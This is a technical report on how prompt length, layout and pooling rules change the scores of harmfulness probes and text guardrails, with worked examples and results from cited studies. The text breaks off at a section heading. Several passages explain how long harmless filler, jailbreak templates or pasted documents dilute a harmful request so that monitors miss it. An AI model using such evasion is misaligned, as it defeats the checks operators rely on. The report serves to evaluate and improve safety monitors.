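# How prompt length, formatting and position in the chat affect harmfulness probes

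## How a probe turns a chat prompt into a harmfulness score

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations and gives a score for whether a prompt asks for something harmful. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes for one token (a word or a piece of a word) at one of its layers. The model has to compute these vectors to reply anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier built on a 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion operations per token.

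Developers use such probes to catch misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind uses them to detect cyberattack requests in public versions of its Gemini model. Ideally the score would depend only on what the user wants, but it can also change with the prompt's length and layout, the presence of a system prompt, and the position of the request in the conversation. This section follows one short request, "How do I break into my neighbour's flat?", from the prompt to the decision to show where these features affect the score.

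### From a message to a row of tokens

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens and continues it. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's widely used model software, each model comes with a chat template that turns a list of messages into that sequence. The template adds fixed markers that show where each message begins and ends and its role. The common roles are system (standing instructions, usually at the start), user and assistant. Meta's *Llama 3.1*, the prompt guide for a family of open models, lists a fourth role for tool output. Many templates also add a few tokens at the end that open the assistant's message. Without them, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

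For the request about the flat, a generic template produces this sequence:

| Part of the sequence, in order | Where it comes from | Read position |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the system message | template | |
| System text, such as an instruction to be helpful | operator | |
| End-of-turn marker, then a marker that opens the user's message | template | |
| "How do I break into my neighbour's flat" | user | part of "all user tokens" |
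| The question mark | user | "last user token"; also part of "all user tokens" |
| End-of-turn marker | template | |
| Marker that opens the assistant's message | template | its final token is the "last token before the reply" |

The model receives the user's eight words among a few dozen tokens that the user never saw. In Meta's example, the system text includes the model's knowledge cut-off and the day's date. The markers around messages also vary between models. Hugging Face compares two models fine-tuned from the same Mistral base, one of which encloses the user's message in a pair of instruction marks while the other labels each speaker by role.

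### Where the probe reads

The model now passes the sequence through its layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model common in probe research, has 32 layers, and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. Whoever builds the probe chooses which layers to use. Kramár and colleagues take activations from one layer in the middle of the model, while Cunningham, Wei and colleagues join the activations of every layer into one long vector.

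The builder must also choose a read position, meaning the token or tokens whose activations the probe uses. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so an activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones. The activation at "break" is therefore the same whether the sentence turns out to be about a neighbour's flat or a bad habit. As Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) point out in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, a representation of the whole request can exist only from its last token onward. The last user token and the last token before the reply are popular positions for this reason. The alternative is to use all user tokens and apply pooling, which combines many activations or scores into one by a rule such as a mean or a maximum.

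The last user token and the last token before the reply carry different information. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared harmful requests that a model had accepted with harmless ones that it had refused. At the earlier position, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the later one they grouped by whether the model refused. Mishra and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 models. A probe at the later position therefore partly measures whether the model is about to refuse.

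Names for token positions are not standard across papers. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses "last user-message token" for the end-of-turn marker, which is five tokens from the end of a Llama-3.1 prompt. Mishra and colleagues mean the last token of the instruction itself, which is the question mark in our example. The two positions are one token apart, but the end-of-turn marker is the same token in every prompt, while the last instruction token depends on how the user ended the sentence.

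### The score and the threshold

The simplest probe is linear. If h is the activation at the read position, the score is

s = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a single constant, and w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Many probes then convert s into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and treat the result as a probability. Training consists of collecting prompts with the labels "harmful" and "harmless", computing their activations, and adjusting w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

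Suppose activations had three entries instead of thousands. Let h = (0.8, −1.2, 2.0), w = (1.5, 0.5, 1.0) and b = −2.0. Then w·h = 1.2 − 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6, so s = 0.6 and σ(s) is about 0.65. Finally, the system flags the prompt if σ(s) is above a threshold. It would flag this prompt at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the activation h lies along it. If extra text changes h by Δh, the score changes by w·Δh, whether or not that change has anything to do with harm.

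### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

A probe's miss rate is the share of harmful prompts that score below the threshold, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that score above it. For example, four harmful prompts might score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five harmless ones 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe misses one of the four harmful prompts, a miss rate of 25%, and flags one of the five harmless prompts, a false-alarm rate of 20%.

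Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so researchers often prefer a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The four harmful and five harmless prompts make 20 pairs. The two highest harmful scores each exceed all five harmless ones, 0.60 exceeds four and 0.30 exceeds three. The harmful score is therefore higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

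AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all nine scores leaves it at 0.85 but puts every harmful prompt below 0.5. Something similar happens with real probes when the prompts change. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold for its harmful-request probes worked on one dataset but did not transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

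### Why false alarms have to be rare

A false-alarm rate of 20% would be far too high for a real service, and even 1% is high, because nearly all traffic is harmless. If 1,000 of a million prompts are harmful, a probe with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 900 of them and flags 9,990 harmless prompts, about eleven false alarms for every real catch. Real catches would outnumber false alarms only if the false-alarm rate fell below roughly 0.09%.

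Ordinary AUROC barely reflects performance at false-alarm rates below 1%, since they make up only a hundredth of the range it averages over. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore graded their probes on a logarithmic scale of false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. When choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss, but they counted a false alarm on harmless security questions that resemble attacks less than a miss.

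Few single probes can meet such a standard, and many systems don't rely on a probe alone. The probe screens everything and passes what it flags to a slower second check, typically another language model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate the compute needed as the first stage's compute plus f times the second's, where f is the fraction of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. In a month-long trial on the traffic of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the cases it received. That system scores whole exchanges, including replies, so these figures are more useful as an example of the two-stage design than as a prediction of error rates for a probe that scores only prompts.

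Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one count as harmless, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model classifies only those in between. With about 8% of prompts sent to the language model, the combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

A second check can correct a false alarm from the first stage but not a miss, because a prompt that scores too low at the first stage never reaches the second. The check also requires extra computation. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that a detector built on a language model takes on the order of a second per item.

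### Three routes from a harmless feature to the score

The question about the flat could also appear underneath a long pasted document, inside a code block, or after ten turns of small talk, and the user would still want the same thing. Length, layout and position are nuisance variables, meaning features of the prompt that can change the probe's score without changing whether the request is harmful. They affect the score through three parts of the calculation: the weights w, the pooling rule and the activation h.

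The error comes from the probe's weights when the nuisance variable was correlated with the label in the training data. If most harmful examples came from a collection of long role-play prompts and most harmless ones were short questions, length separates the two groups nearly as well as harm does, so the probe may learn to use length as a shortcut. Fomin trained probes on a mixture of jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model processes) and plain harmful requests. Of the 17 datasets in the main test, six held only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so any feature that identified one of these datasets also predicted the label. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. It is less clear how much of that drop is due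 to shortcuts. When Fomin took a related probe and removed 14 features identified as shortcuts, its AUROC hardly changed, apparently because other features compensated for them.

Kale and Vishwanath have more direct evidence, though for a different detector. They trained probes to spot prompt injections in the output of an agent's tools. Their training recipe, a standard one, took its harmless examples from other moments of the attacked conversations, so the presence of an attack was tied to the moment in the conversation. They then tested the probes on "clean twins", which keep the same conversation and moment but remove the attack text. The probes still flagged a median of 80% of these in applications they had seen in training. A harmfulness probe runs the same risk if the harmful label in its training data is similarly tied to something other than harmfulness, but the 80% figure applies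 only to this recipe.

Pooling can shift a score even when the weights contain no shortcut. Suppose a harmful request has ten tokens that score +4 each, and the harmless tokens around it score −1 each. With ten harmless tokens the mean is 1.5, and with 990 it is −0.95, although the request's own scores haven't changed. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.69% of short cyberattack prompts and 99.13% of long ones, which placed the request inside whole code repositories. The short and long sets contained different requests, so that comparison alone does not establish the cause. But a linear probe that uses the highest value of a moving average as the score missed only 1.73% of the same long attacks. It also raised false alarms on 13.55% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the probe that averages over all tokens.

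A probe that uses a single token has no pooling rule, but earlier text can still affect its score because the activation at that token depends on everything before it. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested harmfulness probes that use only the prompt's final token, first on plain harmful requests and then on the same requests inside jailbreak templates. Detection fell from 95.0% to 72.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 94.6% to 86.9% on Mistral-7B and from 95.0% to 63.6% on OLMo3-7B. Doda then applied the same probes at earlier tokens. In every missed prompt where a text search could locate the original request (279 of the 696 misses), the probe scored high at the request and low at the end.

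That fits the idea that the added text changed the final activation, but the same probes also scored above the threshold somewhere in every harmless comparison prompt, which weakens high mid-prompt scores as evidence. Jailbreak templates add role play and instructions as well as length, so Doda's result shows that a template can change the activation, but not which of its properties did so.

Each route needs a different remedy. Even with perfectly balanced training data, a probe that averages over a long prompt can miss a short request because the request has little effect on the average. A probe that reads one token avoids this problem, but the change in the activation still affects it. A single pasted document can act through all three routes at once, so an operator can't tell from a lower score alone which of them to fix.

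## What prompt length alone predicts

Length is the easiest of these features to check, because the check needs no language model. Scoring each prompt in a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts by its length gives the AUROC that a detector could achieve by counting characters. The further this AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction, the more a probe could gain from using length as a shortcut. An AUROC of 0.3 is as useful as 0.7, because training can give length a negative weight.

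### Two length-only baselines

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, ran this check on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same theme. The pairing is meant to leave harm as the main difference, but the harmful requests averaged 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8, and character count alone gave an AUROC of 0.654. The average gap is about two words, which few readers would notice.

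In the prompts that Zhang and colleagues study, counting tokens, the units a language model receives, gives almost the same ranking by length as counting characters. The rank correlation was 0.98, and the AUROC for token count was 0.647 to 0.651. An attacker disguises the requests in these prompts, for example by replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same. That replacement roughly quadruples the number of tokens per character, but it does so almost uniformly, so the longest prompts stay the longest. Token and character length may agree less in datasets that mix prose with code or several languages.

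Prompt length alone, with an AUROC of 0.654, is too weak a signal to be useful for detecting harmful prompts. If the lengths of harmful and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a length cut-off with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about 4% of harmful prompts. The baseline still matters for interpreting research results. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 is only slightly better than counting characters, so its score is weak evidence that it has learned something about harm.

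Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, found that prompt length was a weaker predictor of harmfulness in their data. They audited a harmfulness score computed from a model's attention weights, which determine how much one token draws on another. The score is similar to a harmfulness probe, which uses activations instead. Across their test sets, which included paraphrased, translated and encoded prompts, a classifier that used only length had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.62. This held even where encoding made prompts five times longer, because they encoded harmful and harmless prompts alike. Within each test condition, prompt length explained about 4% of the variance in the attention-based score, a correlation of about 0.2.

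The two results are compatible, since 0.62 is not far from 0.654 and the datasets differ. How well length predicts harm depends on how the dataset was built. *Do Anything Now* (2023) studied jailbreak prompts collected from real use and found that they averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times as many as regular prompts. Training data that combines such jailbreaks with short harmless questions has a large gap in length. If the harmless examples are long documents and the harmful ones are plain requests, the gap is reversed, and the probe may learn that long prompts are safe. A length baseline from one dataset does not apply to another, so each training set and each test set needs its own.

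The baseline shows that a shortcut is available, but not that probes use it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) provides evidence that harmfulness probes pick up differences between datasets that are unrelated to harm. It tested one probe at an early layer and one at a middle layer. The middle-layer probe separated harmful from harmless prompts in the same benchmark with an AUROC of 0.933, but it also separated two harmless collections from each other at 0.792. The early-layer probe was better at telling the harmless collections apart (0.866) than at detecting harm (0.643). With a threshold set to block 1% of a general collection of instructions, the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts. Topic probably accounts for much of this, and the study did not isolate the effect of length.

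### Why an ordinary permutation test misses length

Researchers often use a permutation test to check that a probe's result is not luck. They compute the probe's AUROC, randomly shuffle the prompts' "harmful" and "harmless" labels, and compute the AUROC again. They repeat the shuffle thousands of times to see what values could arise by chance. If the original AUROC is higher than nearly all of these values, they call the result significant.

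Shuffling the labels breaks their link to every property of the prompts, including length. A probe that measures only length therefore scores near chance on the shuffled labels and looks significant on the real ones. With 100 prompts in each group, shuffled AUROCs cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The length-only result of 0.654 is almost four standard deviations above that, so a character counter would pass the test easily. Passing the test rules out luck, but it doesn't show which property of the prompts produced the result.

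An ordinary permutation test can be lenient. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on plain text and applied it to prompts in 15 encodings, and it passed the test on 14 of them. They then compared its results with those on encodings that the model could not decode, where any apparent signal must come from something other than the meaning of the text. Only two encodings still stood out. Length is one possible source of the signal that does not come from meaning, because harmful prompts tended to be longer and every encoding they used preserved that tendency.

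A length-stratified permutation test keeps the link between length and label while breaking the others:

1. Sort all prompts by length and divide them into narrow bands, or strata, such as 60 to 69 characters and 70 to 79 characters.
2. Shuffle the labels only among prompts in the same band, so that each band keeps its original number of harmful prompts.
3. Recompute the result, and repeat the shuffle thousands of times.
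4. Compare the real result with this new range of shuffled results.

Suppose a dataset has 20 short prompts, of which 5 are harmful, and 20 long ones, of which 15 are harmful. A probe that gives every long prompt a score of 1 and every short prompt a score of 0 has an AUROC of 0.75. Ordinary shuffling gives an average AUROC of 0.5, so the probe seems to detect harmfulness. Stratified shuffling always leaves 15 harmful prompts among the long ones and 5 among the short ones, so the AUROC is 0.75 every time. The real result is no better than these shuffled ones, which shows that the probe detects nothing beyond length.

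Zhang and colleagues applied the stratified test to chat models, measuring each model's refusal rate on harmful requests minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. For three of four models, this gap exceeded what length could explain by 0.13 to 0.43. The fourth model had no gap. Matching the harmful and harmless requests on length changed the gap by at most 0.024. Length therefore contributed almost nothing to the models' refusals, even though it separated the prompts fairly well. A probe could likewise be unaffected by a length difference in its data, but this has to be tested.

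For probes, Zhang and colleagues used a cruder correction, subtracting the length-only AUROC from the probe's. This is useful as a warning that a probe may do no better than length. When they kept the test requests out of the training data, a probe trained on plain text had AUROCs between 0.618 and 0.811 on encoded prompts across the four models. All of these beat chance, but the lowest is below the 0.654 that length alone achieves. Subtraction is harder to defend as a measurement, because AUROCs are not additive. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 might be detecting only harm, and subtraction would still reduce its score to 0.046. The stratified test avoids this problem and works just as well on a probe's AUROC as on refusal rates.

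In stratified shuffling, wide length bands still contain prompts of different lengths, while narrow bands may contain too few prompts to shuffle. If every long prompt in a dataset is harmful and every short one is harmless, shuffling within bands changes nothing, and no statistical test can distinguish a probe that detects harmfulness from one that detects length. The only remedy is to collect long harmless prompts and short harmful ones. Stratified shuffling also controls only for the feature that defines the bands, so a probe can pass the test and still depend on topic or layout.

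### The number of added tokens and what they say

Comparing prompts of different lengths in an existing dataset can show that length correlates with the probe's score. To find out whether length changes the score, a researcher has to add text to a single request. But any added text also has content, which may affect the score more than the added length does.

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, separated the effects of length and content for prompt-injection detectors, which are classifiers that read the text itself, not another model's activations. One of them, ProtectAI-v2, gave a set of injected instructions an average score of 0.523 when each stood alone and 0.070 when each was inside an ordinary document. Each instruction was to do something other than the model's task, and none had harmful wording. To test whether the document's length or its content caused the drop, Biswas surrounded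 the same instructions with up to 600 characters of either coherent, harmless text or neutral padding.

With no filler, the two versions had the same average score, well above the detector's threshold of 0.028, which was set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. At 600 characters, the average had fallen to 0.007 in coherent text and risen to 0.600 in padding, so two prompts of equal length can get opposite results. Biswas correctly concludes that length did not cause the drop, but the experiment doesn't show that length has no effect. Meaningless padding is odd, and an attack detector may react to that. The other detectors, two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, stayed near zero with any filler, but they barely reacted to the bare instructions, so their scores had almost no room to fall.

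Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, studied much longer texts and detectors closer in purpose to harmfulness probes. They tested 15 text guardrails, which are language models trained to read a prompt or reply and label it safe or unsafe. (The count treats strict and loose settings of the same model as separate guardrails.) The study used two designs:

- In the harmless-fill design, Chen and colleagues placed a short unsafe passage among Wikipedia text until the total reached a set length between 256 and 32,768 words. They had first discarded any Wikipedia text that a guardrail rated unsafe.
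- In the repetition design, they copied the unsafe passage over and over until it reached the same length. The text grew, but all of it was unsafe.

The first design combines length with dilution, in which harmless text weakens the short harmful passage it surrounds. The second design keeps the length but removes the dilution.

| Design | Average miss rate at 256 words | Average miss rate at 32,768 words | Increase |
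|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe passage in harmless fill | 23.96% | 74.90% | 50.94 points |
| Unsafe passage repeated | 14.59% | 32.50% | 17.91 points |

The increase with repetition is about 35% of the increase with harmless fill, so most of the effect came from the harmless text, but a substantial part remained without it. Chen and colleagues suggest that this part may come from limits on how much text the guardrails can process and on how well they handle positions beyond those seen in training. Repetition is an imperfect control, though, because hundreds of copies of one request look nothing like an ordinary prompt, which could itself affect the verdict.

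In another experiment from the same study, Chen and colleagues found that shortening the input helped only if the unsafe passage remained. On six guardrails, the detection rate was 47.8% with the full text. It rose to 70.2% when only the unsafe passage was visible, and fell to 24.0% when only an equal amount of randomly chosen filler was visible.

Chen and colleagues traced the effect inside the six guardrails to the last token, where each model forms its verdict. Between the shortest and longest texts, the share of this token's attention that went to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 when the added length was harmless fill, but rose when it was repetition. The guardrails' preference for "unsafe" over "safe" shrank as the attention fell. A harmfulness probe that uses the last token could be affected in a similar way, because attention also determines what information reaches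 that token's activation. But they tested no probes, and training on short texts may have made the guardrails' decline steeper or shallower than a probe's would be.

The effect of length also varied widely between guardrails. The miss rate of GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B rose from about 16% to 31%, while that of WildGuard-7B rose from about 14% to 99.9%. On average, the share of harmless texts judged safe fell by only 1.3 points, but WildGuard's false-alarm rate rose from about 16% to 43%. At the longest length, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs had an invalid format, and the evaluation counted each of those as the wrong answer. Probes don't have this problem because they always produce a number.

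General-purpose models show a similar decline when used as detectors. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked three chat models to pick out the harmful sentences in prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens. The models found a smaller share of those sentences as the prompts got longer.

### Length sweeps on probes

There is less direct evidence on probes. In their cyberattack tests, Kramár and colleagues did not run a length sweep, which would measure a probe's score on the same request at many prompt lengths.

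Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, reports a small stress test of prompt length. The detector is a small recurrent network that processes a prompt token by token and averages its outputs over all tokens. Its inputs are fixed vectors, one per token, from the embedding table of Mamba-130M, a small language model. The detector doesn't use the model's other layers. Harmful prompts scored above the threshold at all 11 lengths tested, from 5 to 120 tokens. Their scores were least stable between 5 and 15 tokens, as expected when averaging so few values.

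This gives little reassurance about harmfulness probes in general. At the same threshold, the detector flagged 55.7% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects such as security and chemistry, so a harmful prompt could easily stay above it. The longest prompts had 120 tokens, less than a quarter of the length of the average jailbreak in *Do Anything Now* and far below the lengths at which most guardrails failed. And because each token's input vector is fixed, the test can't show how earlier text changes later activations. Still, the result suggests that very short prompts should be tested separately, since most concern about length is about long ones.

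### Is length legitimate evidence?

This report has so far treated length as a nuisance variable, but one could object that it is evidence of harmfulness. Many jailbreaks are longer than ordinary prompts, and some techniques need the space, such as many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. A detector meant to make the fewest errors on a given stream of traffic should use all the available information. On this view, removing length from a probe makes it less accurate for the sake of tidiness.

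The objection is correct for familiar traffic, and an example shows how much length alone can predict. Suppose that 60% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones exceed 500 tokens. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, as in the earlier example, flagging every long prompt would raise 333 false alarms for each harmful prompt caught. Length could still help a probe decide borderline cases.

A linear probe would do this by adding to its score s. If length and content gave independent evidence, the best adjustment would be ln(0.6/0.2), or about +1.1, for a long prompt and ln(0.4/0.8), or about −0.7, for a short one. With a threshold of 0.9 on σ(s), an attack whose content alone gives s = 2.5 has a σ(s) of 0.92 and gets flagged. If the attacker fits the same request into a short prompt, s falls to 1.8, σ(s) falls to 0.86, and the attack passes. A harmless prompt whose content alone gives s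 = 1.2 would pass with a σ(s) of 0.77, but if it is long, σ(s) rises to 0.91 and the probe wrongly flags it.

Both errors come from treating length as evidence about intent. An attacker chooses how long a prompt is and can test different lengths until one works, though a jailbreak may need a long set-up to succeed. Plain harmful requests need no set-up and average only 86 characters in JailbreakBench, so a probe that treats short prompts as safer gives them lower harmfulness scores because they are short.

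If the training data happened to contain long harmless documents, the probe will have learned that long prompts are safe. An attacker can then also lower the score by pasting in a document, in addition to any effect from diluting the harmful text. The relationship between length and harm also changes over time. The jailbreaks in *Do Anything Now* grew longer month by month, often after updates to ChatGPT. A weight that fitted the traffic when the probe was trained may be wrong a few months later because the attackers it is supposed to catch have changed their prompts.

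Penalizing length also raises false alarms for harmless users who write long prompts for ordinary reasons, such as asking about a contract or a piece of code. *Do Anything Now* also found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to regular prompts for role-playing games, so a long, harmless role-play prompt already resembles an attack in content, and a length penalty makes a false alarm more likely still. An overall false-alarm rate can hide this increase, because false alarms on short harmless prompts fall. Reporting the rate separately for each length band would reveal it.

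An operator can still use length to decide how to inspect a text, without treating length as evidence of harm. Chen and colleagues propose this approach for guardrails. One version splits a long text into chunks and checks each, so that any unsafe passage makes up a larger share of the text being checked. Across five benchmarks, this improved the average result of six guardrails by 22%. In such a system, an attacker who adds text changes how the prompt is inspected, but the added length doesn't directly lower its score. A harmless user's long document isn't treated as suspicious because of its length either. Checking more chunks creates more chances for a false alarm, so the threshold for long texts needs to be calibrated separately on long harmless ones.

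## How the pooling rule makes the score depend on length

In a probe that reads every token, pooling involves the same tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms as splitting a text into chunks. If the pooling rule averages the token scores, harmless text lowers the overall score and the probe misses attacks. If the rule takes the highest score, each extra token gives harmless text another chance to cross the threshold.

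### Five pooling rules

Let n be the number of tokens and s_j the score of token j. For a linear probe, s_j = w·h_j + b.

| Rule | Pooled score |
|---|---|
| Mean | (s_1 + … + s_n) / n |
| Attention-weighted mean | (a_1·s_1 + … + a_n·s_n) / (a_1 + … + a_n), where a_j = e^(q·h_j) |
| Exponential moving average | the highest E_j, where E_j = α·s_j + (1 − α)·E_(j−1) and E_0 = 0 |
| Maximum | the highest s_j |
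| Rolling window | the highest average over any w neighbouring tokens |

The mean gives every token the same weight, 1/n. An attention-weighted probe learns a second list of numbers, q, which determines how much each token counts. Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation through a small neural network, then apply several weightings, called heads, and add up the results. Their MultiMax probe keeps the heads but takes the highest score from each instead of a weighted mean.

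Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used an exponential moving average because probes that use the plain mean did worse on long inputs. They train the probe with the plain mean and switch to the moving average only when they run the trained probe. With α = 0.5, the current token makes up half of the running score and the previous two make up a quarter and an eighth, so the score depends mostly on the last few tokens. On prompts about biological weapons, the mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried, which takes about 0.6% as much compute to run as the main model. With the moving average, the probe ranked between classifiers that take 2% and 9% as much.

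Rolling-window pooling averages over each window of a fixed number of tokens, then takes the highest average. Kramár and colleagues use ten-token windows and weight the tokens within each window by attention.

### One request in a growing prompt

Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that score +5 each, every other token in the prompt scores −1, and the threshold is 0. With m other tokens, the mean score is (100 − m)/(20 + m). This falls to zero at m = 100, so a 120-token prompt is long enough to hide the request from the probe.

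Now suppose an attention-weighted probe gives each harmful token e^4, or about 55, times the weight of a harmless one. With m harmless tokens, the weighted score is (100·e^4 − m)/(20·e^4 + m), which reaches zero when m is about 5,460.

| Other tokens | Mean | Attention-weighted mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| 1,000 | −0.88 | 2.13 | 5.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | −0.41 | 5.00 |
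| 900,000 | −1.00 | −0.99 | 5.00 |

Attention therefore delays dilution but does not remove it. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any softmax weights, where each token's e^x is divided by the sum of e^x over all tokens. If the largest and smallest exponents in a prompt of n tokens differ by at most δ, no token's weight can exceed e^δ/n. For a fixed δ, this limit falls towards zero as the prompt grows.

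The prompt length at which this matters depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in the attention heads of two Gemma models on about 4,000 tokens of code. It averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger, though single heads reached 14.8 and 32.7. These heads belong to language models, not to a probe, so the values only give a sense of scale. If a probe favoured the harmful tokens by a factor of e^5.7, or about 300, the score in the example would reach zero at about 30,000 other tokens. Keeping it above zero among 900,000 would take a factor of about 9,000, or e^9.1. A probe could learn such a factor, but training on short prompts does little to reward it.

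The maximum stays at 5 however long the prompt is, but a longer harmless prompt is more likely to raise a false alarm. If each harmless token has a chance p of scoring above the threshold, and the tokens are independent, a harmless prompt of n tokens raises a false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 in 100,000, that is about 1% for 1,000 tokens and over 99.9% for 900,000. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the actual false-alarm rate should rise more slowly with length. Under the same independence assumption, a false-alarm rate of 1% at 900,000 tokens would require p to be about 1 in 90 million. The operator would need a much higher threshold to achieve that, and some real attacks would score below it.

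The moving average and the rolling window both reduce the effect of stray tokens. If one harmless token scores +5 among neighbours at −1, the maximum is 5, the moving average with α = 0.5 peaks at 2, and the best ten-token average is −0.4. Only the rolling window keeps this prompt below the threshold. The rolling window still gives the 20-token request the full 5, because a whole window fits inside the request. However, two stray tokens in the same window would cause a false alarm, and this is more likely in a long prompt because it has more windows.

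### What happened with Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested all of these rules, or close variants, on harmfulness probes that detect only one kind of harm, cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes without long prompts. The training set had 3,175 examples, including 41 multi-turn attacks, and the short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens each. They also used short prompts to set the thresholds. For each design, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error.

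To make long harmless prompts, which averaged over 900,000 tokens, they added whole code repositories on related subjects to ordinary coding requests. They built the long attacks in a similar way, with the harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
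|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Rolling window with attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 9.74% | 4.76% | 0.1% | 1.72% |
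| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

The probes that average over the whole prompt failed as the example predicts. The attention probe did slightly better than the plain mean but still missed seven out of eight long attacks. The paper says that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long inputs, but in its main results the attention probe missed attacks instead and raised no false alarms on the long harmless prompts.

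The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every long attack, but it also flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts, so its perfect detection rate means little. If token scores were independent, prompts would need about 150 times as many tokens for the flag rate to rise from 1.12% to 82.14%. A 900,000-token prompt is 150 times as long as a 6,000-token one. Most short coding requests are probably shorter than 6,000 tokens, which suggests that the scores of nearby tokens tend to rise and fall together. The number of heads also matters, because each head adds its own maximum. A MultiMax probe with fewer heads flagged 7.76% of the long harmless prompts.

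Two pairs of rows differ almost only in the pooling rule. The linear probes share the same training method, yet the moving average caught nearly all the long attacks that the mean missed. In most of these prompts, the request's own tokens must still have scored high, but the mean diluted their scores. Stray tokens in the code can't explain the catches, because the moving average flagged far fewer of the long harmless prompts. The attention probe shows a similar change when MultiMax replaces its weighted mean, but false alarms increase much more. These comparisons don't fully isolate the pooling rule, because each rule had its own threshold and its own version selected from the 100.

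The study is much less informative about length itself, because the long attacks used different requests, added a lot of code and varied where the request appeared. Kramár and colleagues also gave the same prompts to language models with instructions to detect attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% of the short attacks and 6.06% of the long ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.01% and 13.42%. The long attacks were therefore not harder to recognise in general. But the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.37% of the short attacks and 55.41% of the long ones, so a detector with no separate pooling step can fail on long prompts too. Many of the text guardrails that Chen and colleagues tested also failed on long prompts.

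The best probes differ by only a few missed attacks. The paper's appendix gives conflicting counts of the long attacks, but nearly all the miss rates match a whole number of misses out of 231. If the total is 231, the rolling-window probe missed 7 long attacks and AlphaEvolve's design missed 11.

### Designs that handled long prompts

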